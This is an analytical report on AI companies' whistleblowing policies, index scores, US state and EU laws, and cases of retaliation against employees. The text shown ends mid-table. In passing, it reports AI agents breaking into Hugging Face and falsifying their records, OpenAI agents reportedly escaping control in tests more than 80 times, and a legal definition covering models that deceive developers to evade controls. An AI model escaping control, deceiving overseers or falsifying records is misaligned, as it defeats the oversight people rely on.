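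OpenAI's list of misconduct includes "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks", and the company expects staff to report colleagues who do this. The list also includes taking documents out of OpenAI's computer systems, unless the law protects it, so someone who copies a test result as proof could break the policy before contacting anyone.

In a statement published with the policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguished between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets. It still prohibits current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. The distinction is reasonable but can be hard to apply. A warning about a model is more credible if it describes what the model did in an internal test, and the company may regard that as confidential.

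An appendix for the European Union is more permissive. It tells staff there that the law may protect them if they go public in any of these circumstances:

- they have reported the problem internally or to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action in time
- they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public
- they reasonably believe that going to an authority would expose them to retaliation or lead to the destruction of evidence.

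An employee in Dublin may therefore have protection that the policy does not offer a colleague in San Francisco who tells a journalist the same thing.

Companies differ in how far they protect reports to outside safety groups. OpenAI protects reports to government bodies that enforce laws or have legal authority to receive reports. METR is not a government body, so giving it confidential information without permission would probably count as misconduct. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government but is not a regulator, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's policy protects reports to it. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic full marks for protecting reports to AI safety bodies. Anthropic's policy also seems to let research partners and evaluation organisations file reports themselves, though AIWI was unsure how far this extends.

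The table turns these differences into checkable criteria. Anthropic's answers on reply dates, regulators, journalists and appeals follow the institute's scores.

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Can staff report a danger that breaks no law or company rule? | Yes | Not under the public policy |
| Does someone who reports a safety concern get an answer by a fixed date? | No | No |
| Can staff go to a regulator without telling the company first? | Yes | Yes |
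| Does the policy protect anyone who talks to a journalist? | Only in the EU, in limited cases | No |
| Can the reporter appeal against the result? | No | No |
| Does the policy promise the board regular updates on reports? | No | Yes, quarterly |

A company could pass the test on reply deadlines by sending an automatic email, so the deadline should be for a decision with reasons. It could also send appeals back to the executive who made the first decision, so an assessor should count an appeal only if the policy names somebody to hear it who took no part in that decision.

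### AIWI's transparency levels

AIWI's *AI Companies* sorts companies by how much they reveal about their whistleblowing systems:

- **Level 0:** the company discloses that it has a policy, perhaps with a contact address and a general promise not to retaliate.
- **Level 1:** it publishes the policy, including who is protected, what they can report, how investigations work and how to report outside the company.
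- **Level 2:** it publishes outcome figures and evidence that it reviews and improves the system.

The levels measure only openness. As AIWI points out, a company could do well on them while publishing figures that show unhappy whistleblowers and cases of retaliation.

Two assessors could still disagree about whether a company meets Level 1. AIWI's description of that level includes deadlines for feedback and a process for appeals. AIWI put OpenAI at Level 1 based on its three-page policy from 2024, although its own evaluation found no commitment in that policy to keep reporters informed. The rating isn't a mistake, because AIWI presents the items as examples rather than requirements, but a stricter assessor could reasonably have decided against it.

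### The campaign to publish policies

In July 2025 AIWI launched a campaign on Capitol Hill asking AI companies to reach at least Level 1, which only OpenAI had done. According to Whistleblower-Netzwerk's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025), more than 30 organisations and experts backed the campaign, including Transparency International, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig.

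AIWI argues that insiders need to know how a channel works before they risk using it. It cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. But most whistleblowers report internally first, as did about three-quarters of the people who received SEC awards in 2021. The two figures cover different groups, so they can't show how much riskier an internal report is.

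The campaign also argued that companies lose nothing by publishing their whistleblowing policies, since these contain procedures and no trade secrets. That is a good argument for publishing, but it also means that a published policy is only weak evidence of a good safety culture.

Some companies were supportive, but The Information reported that one, which it did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. Anthropic published its RSP policy that December. AIWI described Anthropic as the first major AI company to publish such a policy without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. That seems a little generous, because Transformer reported that AIWI had been lobbying companies in public and in private, and California's new whistleblower rules for AI developers took effect the following month.

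AIWI had also sent OpenAI a detailed evaluation of its 2024 policy. OpenAI replied that it was already working on a revision, so it's hard to know how much difference the evaluation made. AIWI judged that the January policy at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. One of those concerned the heavy involvement of the legal team, whose duty is to the company and not to the person reporting. The new policy gives Compliance the central role instead, but OpenAI does not explain how independent Compliance is from the lawyers or the executives.

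AIWI's web table still lists Anthropic as failing Level 1, because the table predates the December publication. AIWI promised in-depth evaluations of both companies' current policies, but neither seems to have appeared by December 2026. Its most detailed published analysis therefore covers an OpenAI policy that no longer applies.

### The Future of Life Institute's 29 scores

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, has the fullest comparison of the policies. It rates each company from 0 to 10 on 29 sub-indicators. The institute drew most of them from ISO 37002 (the international standard for whistleblowing systems), guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), and the EU's 2019 whistleblowing directive, and added some that are specific to AI. The table gives its rounded score for each group.

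| Group | Items | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who can use them | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Investigations | 5 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Governance and quality checks | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AI safety provisions | 4 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |

Most of the leading companies' averages have risen a good deal since the Future of Life Institute first scored their policies this way in summer 2025. The winter figures come from the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

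| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A company shouldn't expect to score 10, since the ISO 37002 standard itself got 8.35 when the institute marked it in 2025. Weak whistleblowing systems are common outside AI too. *The Lowlights Report* (2026), from the French business school EDHEC, has that title because "there aren't really any highlights". It draws on 219 uses of a benchmark based on ISO 37002 and EU rules.

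Like Wang and colleagues, the institute gives 0 when it finds no information, so a 0 doesn't prove that a company lacks the protection.

### Recomputing the averages

The overall score is the average of the five group averages. Anthropic's unrounded group averages are 8.25, 7, 3, 0 and 10, so its score is:

(8.25 + 7 + 3 + 0 + 10) / 5 = 5.65

This rounds to the published 5.7. Since the groups differ in size, an item in the four-item group on AI safety counts twice as much as one in the eight-item group on reporting channels. If all 29 items counted equally, Google would score 5.90, Anthropic 5.86 and OpenAI 5.83, which is practically a tie.

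The index makes small errors in three companies' averages. Google scored 10 on all four AI safety items, but the index gives it an average of 9 for the group. Correcting this raises Google's overall score from 5.6 to 5.8 and moves it past Anthropic into first place. The index also gives xAI an average of 1.0 and Mistral 0.5, but their individual scores average 1.2 and 0.1.

### Checking the scores against the policy

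Some individual scores are harder to defend. OpenAI got 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, in which investigators can exchange messages with someone whose name they don't know. Yet OpenAI's policy says the Integrity Line "allows us to communicate with you while maintaining your anonymity". The institute had given OpenAI 10 on this item in summer 2025, when the company's policy was much shorter.

OpenAI also got 0 for protecting people who report AI risks to safety bodies or regulators, but half marks would be fairer. Its policy covers regulators and links to the California attorney general's hotline for reports of potentially catastrophic safety problems, though it doesn't clearly cover safety bodies.

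Other scores are too generous. OpenAI got 10 for each of the two items on deadlines, although its deadlines don't apply to safety concerns. It also got 10 for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. OpenAI had told the institute that staff could report to a board member or committee, but its policy doesn't list either as a place to send a report. AIWI lists the lack of a separate process for complaints about senior leaders among the policy's gaps.

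The next table makes these corrections one after another.

| Correction to OpenAI's scores | Overall score |
|---|---|
| None | 5.4 |
| Anonymous two-way reporting, from 0 to 10 | 5.6 |
| Reports to safety bodies and regulators, from 0 to 5 | 5.9 |
| Both deadlines, from 10 to 0, because safety concerns have none | 5.1 |
| Separate channel for complaints about executives, from 10 to 0 | 4.8 |

OpenAI's policy ranks first in the industry after two corrections, but well behind Google's and Anthropic's after four. Another reader might reject some of these corrections, since a deadline for misconduct, for example, is worth something even to someone who cares mainly about safety. Because the ranking depends on a few such judgements, an outsider can't use it to tell which of the three policies is best. The much larger gap between those three and xAI is more meaningful, although xAI's low score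 partly reflects how little it has disclosed.

### Scores for policies that nobody can read

Google has no public whistleblowing policy beyond its code of conduct. Its high score depends on its answers to a survey, which the Future of Life Institute published in *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). In 2026 Google replied only that nothing had changed.

Google's average more than tripled between the summer and winter editions of 2025, after it answered the survey. Meta's more than doubled in summer 2026, when it answered too. These increases may reflect better protections, but a company could also raise its score by describing what it already had. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) confirms that Anthropic scored 4.7 in winter 2025, before it had published any whistleblowing policy.

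The survey answers aren't always a reliable guide. One question was whether a company's policy protects staff who go to outsiders, such as regulators, accredited journalists or civil society groups, when internal channels fail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all chose the strongest answer, that the protection is broad. In summer 2026 the institute gave Google 10 for protecting disclosure to the media, OpenAI 5 and Anthropic 0. OpenAI's answer is hard to reconcile with its own policy, which offers no such protection outside the EU. Google scored highest of the three, but the public has no policy text to compare with its answer.

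Meta's marks raise a similar problem. It told the institute it was still developing procedures for reporting catastrophic dangers and breaches of its AI safety framework. It nevertheless got 10 for protecting people who report those breaches, because it had also said its existing policy covered them.

AIWI cites an older evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands that put Google in the bottom three. That study used a different method, so it doesn't prove that the institute's more favorable view of Google is wrong, but it is a good reason to want to see the policy.

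The institute has sensible reasons to use surveys. Ignoring them would give a company no credit for protections that exist but aren't in its public documents, and a company that lies in a published answer risks being contradicted by its staff. The solution is to publish two scores, one based only on public documents and one that also counts the company's survey answers. Readers could then see how much of Google's 5.6 depends on its answers.

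Employees may not be familiar with their company's whistleblowing policy even if it is public. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier AI companies and found that many did not know about their employer's whistleblowing system or did not understand it. One former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone took training on how to use it.

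## What the law now requires companies to protect and disclose

Companies can't change whistleblower laws the way they can change their own policies. But most of these laws only protect people who report illegal acts, and releasing a dangerous AI model may be legal. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has narrowed this gap by protecting some staff who warn of very large dangers, even if their company has broken no rule. It also makes some kinds of concealment illegal, so the state's ordinary whistleblower law covers staff who report them.

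### Whom California protects

The act (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) protects a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This clearly includes someone who tests whether a model can help make a biological weapon. It less clearly includes a product engineer who comes across the same test result, and the definition doesn't mention contractors or former employees. OpenAI's own policy is broader and covers everyone who works for the company.

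A covered employee can report either of two things:

- a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk
- a breach of the act's own rules on what companies must publish and report.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. Harm that builds up one person at a time doesn't count. At least eight states are suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An employee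 who had warned about those harms would not have been reporting a catastrophic risk.

The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The list doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. No contract or company policy may block these reports.

Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee every month and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter, excluding any who are accused in the report. The monthly update partly makes up for a weakness in OpenAI's published policy, which sets no deadline for answering safety concerns, though a company could comply by writing "still under review" each month.

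The remedies are fairly strong. An employee who sues for retaliation must show that the report probably contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. OpenAI's ban on retaliation excludes honest feedback and performance management, but in a California court OpenAI would have to prove that a bad review was one of these. A judge can order temporary relief before the trial, taking into account whether the company's action would frighten other staff. The judge can also make a losing company pay the employee's legal fees.

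### What California makes companies disclose

The same large companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the unredacted text for five years.

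The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large company has followed its framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

Companies must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow, and three of the four kinds of incident it covers involve death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

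By that definition, the break-in by about 700 AI agents at another company, Hugging Face, may not have been a critical safety incident, and so may not have triggered the main reporting duty in California's main AI safety law. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The outside investigators found small falsifications in the agents' records, but a lawyer could argue either way about whether these increased catastrophic risk.

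### Illinois and New York

Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its whistleblower section is nearly the same as California's but lacks the rules on legal fees, burden of proof and temporary relief. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives employees no right to sue under it, and its main civil penalty doesn't cover retaliation. An employee who faced retaliation would probably have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act, which remains in force.

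Illinois' main addition is a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. The auditor must have access to unredacted versions of what the company publishes under the act, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must assess whether the company has given enough power to the senior staff responsible for its framework, a test close to the one OpenAI and Anthropic failed in the White House study. But the audit covers only the act's section on frameworks, publications and false statements, so the auditor doesn't have to check how the company treats whistleblowers or whether it reports incidents.

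The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* focuses on publication and incident reports and has no whistleblower protections. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists this among the main differences between the RAISE Act and California's SB 53. Whistleblower Network News reported that an earlier version of the New York act banned retaliation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation for each employee.

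| Provision | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | January 2027 |
| Bans retaliation against whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lets staff sue under the act | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Requires independent audits | No | Yes, yearly | No |
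| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The two newer laws also have a better starting point for the 72-hour deadline, which runs from when a company learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. The company therefore can't easily delay its report by treating "discovery" as the end of a long investigation. However, all three states use practically the same narrow definition of a reportable incident.

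### Europe

The EU's 2019 whistleblowing directive protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. If an employer harms someone who has made a report, the employer has to prove that it had another reason for doing so. Since 2 August 2026 the directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring software, but the proposal left the whistleblowing date unchanged.

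The directive still requires a report to concern a breach of EU law or conduct that defeats the law's purpose, so it is narrower than SB 53 for someone who wants to report a danger that breaks no law. However, it protects a much wider range of people. They can report directly to an authority, and can go public in the limited circumstances that OpenAI's European appendix describes.

### A result missing from a system card

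Suppose a test shows that a new model can give expert-level help with a biological weapon. The company releases the model with a system card that leaves out the result, and an employee notices the omission.

The omission is probably illegal in California, because the company must summarise the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments. The company could argue that a summary needn't include every result, but the employee is still protected if they had reasonable cause to believe that it broke the law.

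| Law | Does it protect the report? | Who can receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, for a covered employee | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate |
| California's general whistleblower law | Probably, for other employees, because the omission may be illegal | A government agency, or a manager or colleague who can investigate |
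| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Probably, for a covered employee | The same kinds of people, plus the state's emergency management agency |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | No, but the state's general whistleblower law probably would | A manager or a public body |
| EU directive | Only if the omission breaches EU law | The company's internal channel or an authority, and the public in limited cases |

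The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to give their test results to the EU's AI Office, but not to publish a system card. A company that left a result out of its public card might not have breached the Act if it sent that result to the AI Office.

Now suppose the missing result shows that the model encourages users who seem delusional. SB 53 probably doesn't require the company to publish that, so the employee would need to show that the omission broke some other law, such as one against deceiving consumers. Many of the negative safety results outsiders most want to see are of this kind. In either case, none of the American laws in the table protects an employee who sends the result to a journalist or METR.

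### Federal proposals

Congress has not yet passed a comparable law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and MeriTalk listed co-sponsors from both parties. The bill is partly a response to agreements that discourage people from speaking after they leave, and it would protect both current and former employees, according to his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. These employees could report safety failures to Congress, the Justice Department or their managers. Anyone who suffered retaliation could get their job back, with double back pay.

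In our example, the bill would probably protect the employee who reported the biological weapon result, whatever their job at the company. But Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), updated in June 2026, shows no progress since the Senate sent the bill to a committee on 15 May 2025. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

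Other federal proposals would override parts of the state laws. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general opposed an attempt to do so through a defence bill, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). IAPP reported that a White House order also sought to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding.

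In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had privately given congressional offices its own draft bill. The bill would require frontier AI companies to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. In exchange, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, it would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Only a federal judge could halt a model, and only if the Commerce Department requested it and the danger was imminent and about as large as California's threshold for catastrophic risk.

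Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino argued that Congress should override state AI safety law only if it sets a very strong federal standard, and then only narrowly. The draft let states keep their whistleblower laws, child protection rules and common law on liability, and it favoured the states wherever its wording was ambiguous. He added that Anthropic would revise the text to make the states' role clearer.

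Mowshowitz replied that the draft bill was nowhere near a very strong federal standard. His *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a more positive view from Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker in key ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House. The draft included weaker powers to write new rules and to shut down models in an emergency, but it gave auditors better access to information. Bullock also saw a case for limiting emergency powers that a president could abuse against a company he disliked.

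Cimino's point about whistleblower laws is less reassuring than it sounds, because one of the two things a covered employee can report in California is a breach of the state's disclosure rules. If federal law overrode those rules, the employee would have less to report under state law, even with the ban on retaliation still in force. The draft's own whistleblower protections might fill the gap, depending on their wording.

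The draft bill is also evidence about Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* notes that the company had written in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Two assessors could easily disagree about whether the draft is strong enough to fit that position. They could more easily agree that Anthropic asked Congress to override three kinds of state duties, and that the public learned of the proposal from a leak rather than from the company.

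### Enforcement so far

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent complaint under SB 53 in February 2026. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework required for a model with strong hacking abilities (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI denied breaking the law and called the framework's wording ambiguous. The Midas Project replied that, if so, OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said the alleged breach was especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little.

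The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law, but no penalty under SB 53 seems to have followed by early December. The dispute exposes a weakness in the act, which gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks because they can be penalized for breaking them. A company can also loosen its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification.

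California's largest case so far relies on older laws. In August the state opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and at the end of September it served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued OpenAI on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices in general, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support the claim under that law.

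The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so it would take 400 violations to match a single maximum penalty under SB 53. It also wants the court to order changes to how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost OpenAI far more than the penalties.

The complaint also calls the break-in the predictable result of an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published. No court has ruled on the claims.

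According to IBTimes UK, the complaint cites OpenAI's admission to the state that its agents had escaped its control in tests more than 80 times. OpenAI's September disclosures had contained six reports. The two figures may not measure the same thing, and one published report can cover many events. But the gap is large enough that, whatever the court decides, an assessor should ask OpenAI which of these escapes it has described publicly.

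### What a disclosure signals once the law requires it

SB 53's preamble acknowledges that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Now that the law requires them to, a framework is weaker evidence that a company cares about safety. If 90% of careful companies and 40% of careless ones would publish one by choice, finding a framework would raise an assessor's estimate that a company is careful from 50% to 69%. If the law raises those shares to 99% and 95%, finding one would raise the estimate only to 51%. A missing framework would still be a bad sign, lowering the estimate to about 17%.

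Quarterly reports to the board also used to distinguish Anthropic's published policy from OpenAI's, but California now requires both companies to share reports from the anonymous channel with their directors every quarter. An assessor should therefore give credit mainly for what goes beyond the law.

| Practice | What the law already requires | What would still be informative |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | A published framework that the company follows | Precise limits that could delay a profitable model |
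| System card | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Bad results about other dangers, and tests that failed |
| Incident reports | Confidential reports to the state about a narrow set of events | Prompt public reports, including near misses |
| Whistleblowing channel | An anonymous channel for covered employees | The same protection for all staff and contractors, and for smaller dangers |
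| Redactions | A description and justification | Letting an outside reviewer say whether the cuts matter |
| Outside review | A yearly compliance audit in Illinois from 2028 | A reviewer who chooses the questions and can study unreleased models |

The ban on false statements makes some voluntary statements more credible, because a company that claims to have followed its framework now risks a penalty if the claim is false. A $1 million penalty is a small deterrent for a company with billions in revenue, but a lawsuit could also force the company to hand over internal records. The risk may also lead lawyers to replace clear statements with vague ones, so an assessor should check whether a company's safety claims became less specific after January 2026.

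### New data from the states

The laws will also produce information that companies don't write themselves.

| Information | First due | What it will leave out |
|---|---|---|
| California's report on critical safety incidents | From 1 January 2027 | Company names, and incidents outside the narrow definition |
| California's report on what covered employees told the attorney general | From 1 January 2027 | Company names, and reports that stayed inside companies |
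| New York's report on critical safety incidents | From 1 January 2028 | Company names |
| Audit reports on companies covered by Illinois' law | After the first audits, from 2028 | Redacted material, and the treatment of whistleblowers |
| Illinois' report on critical safety incidents | By 1 January 2029 | Company names |

California's two reports to the legislature and the governor will contain only anonymised totals, and the underlying reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Since only a few companies build frontier models, even a total could identify one of them, and the state may withhold details to prevent that. The employee report won't give outsiders the outcome figures they need to judge a particular company's whistleblowing system either.

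The totals would be much more useful if companies also published their own counts. Suppose the state counts nine critical safety incidents in a year, and the companies' published counts add up to six. Some of the difference might come from reports by members of the public, but the rest would be incidents that companies reported confidentially and left out of their public counts. Another checkable criterion could therefore be whether a company publishes the number of critical safety incidents it reported to each state that year, even if the number is zero.

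## What happens to employees who object

OpenAI's policy and California law both ban retaliation, but outsiders learn little about how well such a ban works until an employee's objection embarrasses the company. Most of the public cases come from OpenAI. That may mean it treats critics badly, or that its staff are unusually willing to talk.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, a forum post from that spring, refusing meant giving up shares that made up 85% of his family's net worth.

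Vox published the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement in May. Departing staff who refused to sign it, or who later broke it, could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned). The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Vox then found that company documents he had signed in 2023 gave OpenAI similar powers. His signature doesn't prove that he had read them, but it would also be concerning if a chief executive didn't know how his company silences its critics.

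OpenAI backed down within days. A spokesperson later said it had "voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees", according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). The notice to former staff had made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company also promises not to criticise the former employee.

The contracts are better evidence than most disputes provide, because anyone could read them. They also show that silence from former employees can be misleading. Before May 2024, an outsider who noticed how rarely former OpenAI staff criticised the company might have concluded that they had few complaints.

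### The right to warn

The open letter from thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed on 4 June. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes its claim that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The signers asked the companies to accept four principles:

1. Make no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, enforce none, and never punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
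2. Give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can raise these concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

No frontier AI company seems to have adopted all four. OpenAI has mostly accepted the first. It meets only part of the second, because its anonymous reporting line goes to its own Compliance team. The fourth is the most demanding, and OpenAI's policy includes something like it only in the European Union.

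Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* questioned whether the signers' alarm was representative, observing that most OpenAI employees seemed content and that people still competed for jobs there. That is fair, but the thirteen signers could still be right about a risk that their colleagues don't mind.

In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers told the SEC, the American financial regulator, that the company's agreements could illegally penalise staff who took concerns to federal regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley's staff asked OpenAI twice that month for its past and current agreements. Press Herald reported that OpenAI had not supplied them by 1 August. OpenAI said its policy protected reports to any government agency. AIWI has found no public sign that the SEC acted on the complaint, but credits the case with influencing Grassley's whistleblower bill and California's SB 53.

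### Similar clauses at Anthropic and Meta

In the summer of 2024, a critic on LessWrong alleged that Anthropic, too, had used secret non-disparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had never tied them to vested equity but had included them in some severance agreements. He said Anthropic had since removed the clause from its standard agreement. He added that people who had signed a non-disparagement agreement were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against anyone who raised safety concerns.

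Anthropic handled the problem more openly than OpenAI had, though only after OpenAI's scandal and a public accusation. Its waiver covers only safety concerns, so a former employee who wants to criticise Anthropic's lobbying, for example, has to guess whether the company would count that as one.

Meta used a non-disparagement clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former public policy director at Facebook, after she published a critical memoir, *Careless People*, in March 2025. The clause was in her 2017 severance agreement, and within days an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book. In September 2025 the British MP Louise Haigh told Parliament that Wynn-Williams faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Meta replied that she had signed the agreement voluntarily and had not yet had to pay anything. It also disputes much of the book and says it dismissed her for poor performance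 and toxic behaviour.

The book is mostly about Facebook's conduct before the current AI boom. But an AI researcher at Meta who has signed a similar clause can work out that twenty critical statements could cost them $1 million.

### Dismissals over confidential information

A dismissal is harder to judge than a contract because the company usually gives a reason unrelated to dissent, and outsiders can't check it. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher at Google, left in December 2020 after a dispute about a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Two months later Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead on the ethics team, accusing her of moving confidential documents out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

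OpenAI's first well-known case came in April 2024, when it fired the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and his colleague Pavel Izmailov. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* notes that the firings followed an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what the two had supposedly leaked. Aschenbrenner said he had only shown a harmless brainstorming document to three outside researchers. In his account, summarised in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he had also sent the board a memo about poor security, and OpenAI told him it wouldn't have fired him if he hadn't sent it. OpenAI has said his security concerns did not lead to his departure.

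People who work on safety often talk to outsiders as part of their jobs, so an investigator who looks for a breach of confidentiality among them has a good chance of finding one. The breach may be real, but a company that enforces strict rules loosely can choose whom to punish.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On or about 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety:

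- **Korbak** studied whether people could still monitor models by reading their written reasoning. He was also OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.
- **Balesni**, a founding member of Apollo Research, tested models for misalignment. He was trying to get several companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning nobody can read.
- **Wang** had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute and helped to run OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. She coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up.

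All three had been outspoken. Mowshowitz quotes a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy that I'm allowed to say" so.

The trouble seems to have begun with a leak. On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused", though he too was worried about a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Security staff called in several employees, including these three, whom they asked to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected that the leak had come through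 Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outsiders who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. They found that some of the researchers had set their messages to him on Signal, an encrypted app, to disappear. A week later OpenAI fired all three in separate meetings at 2 p.m.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | Researcher's reply | OpenAI's later comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are a common security precaution | It had not approved Signal, but Signal was not the only reason |
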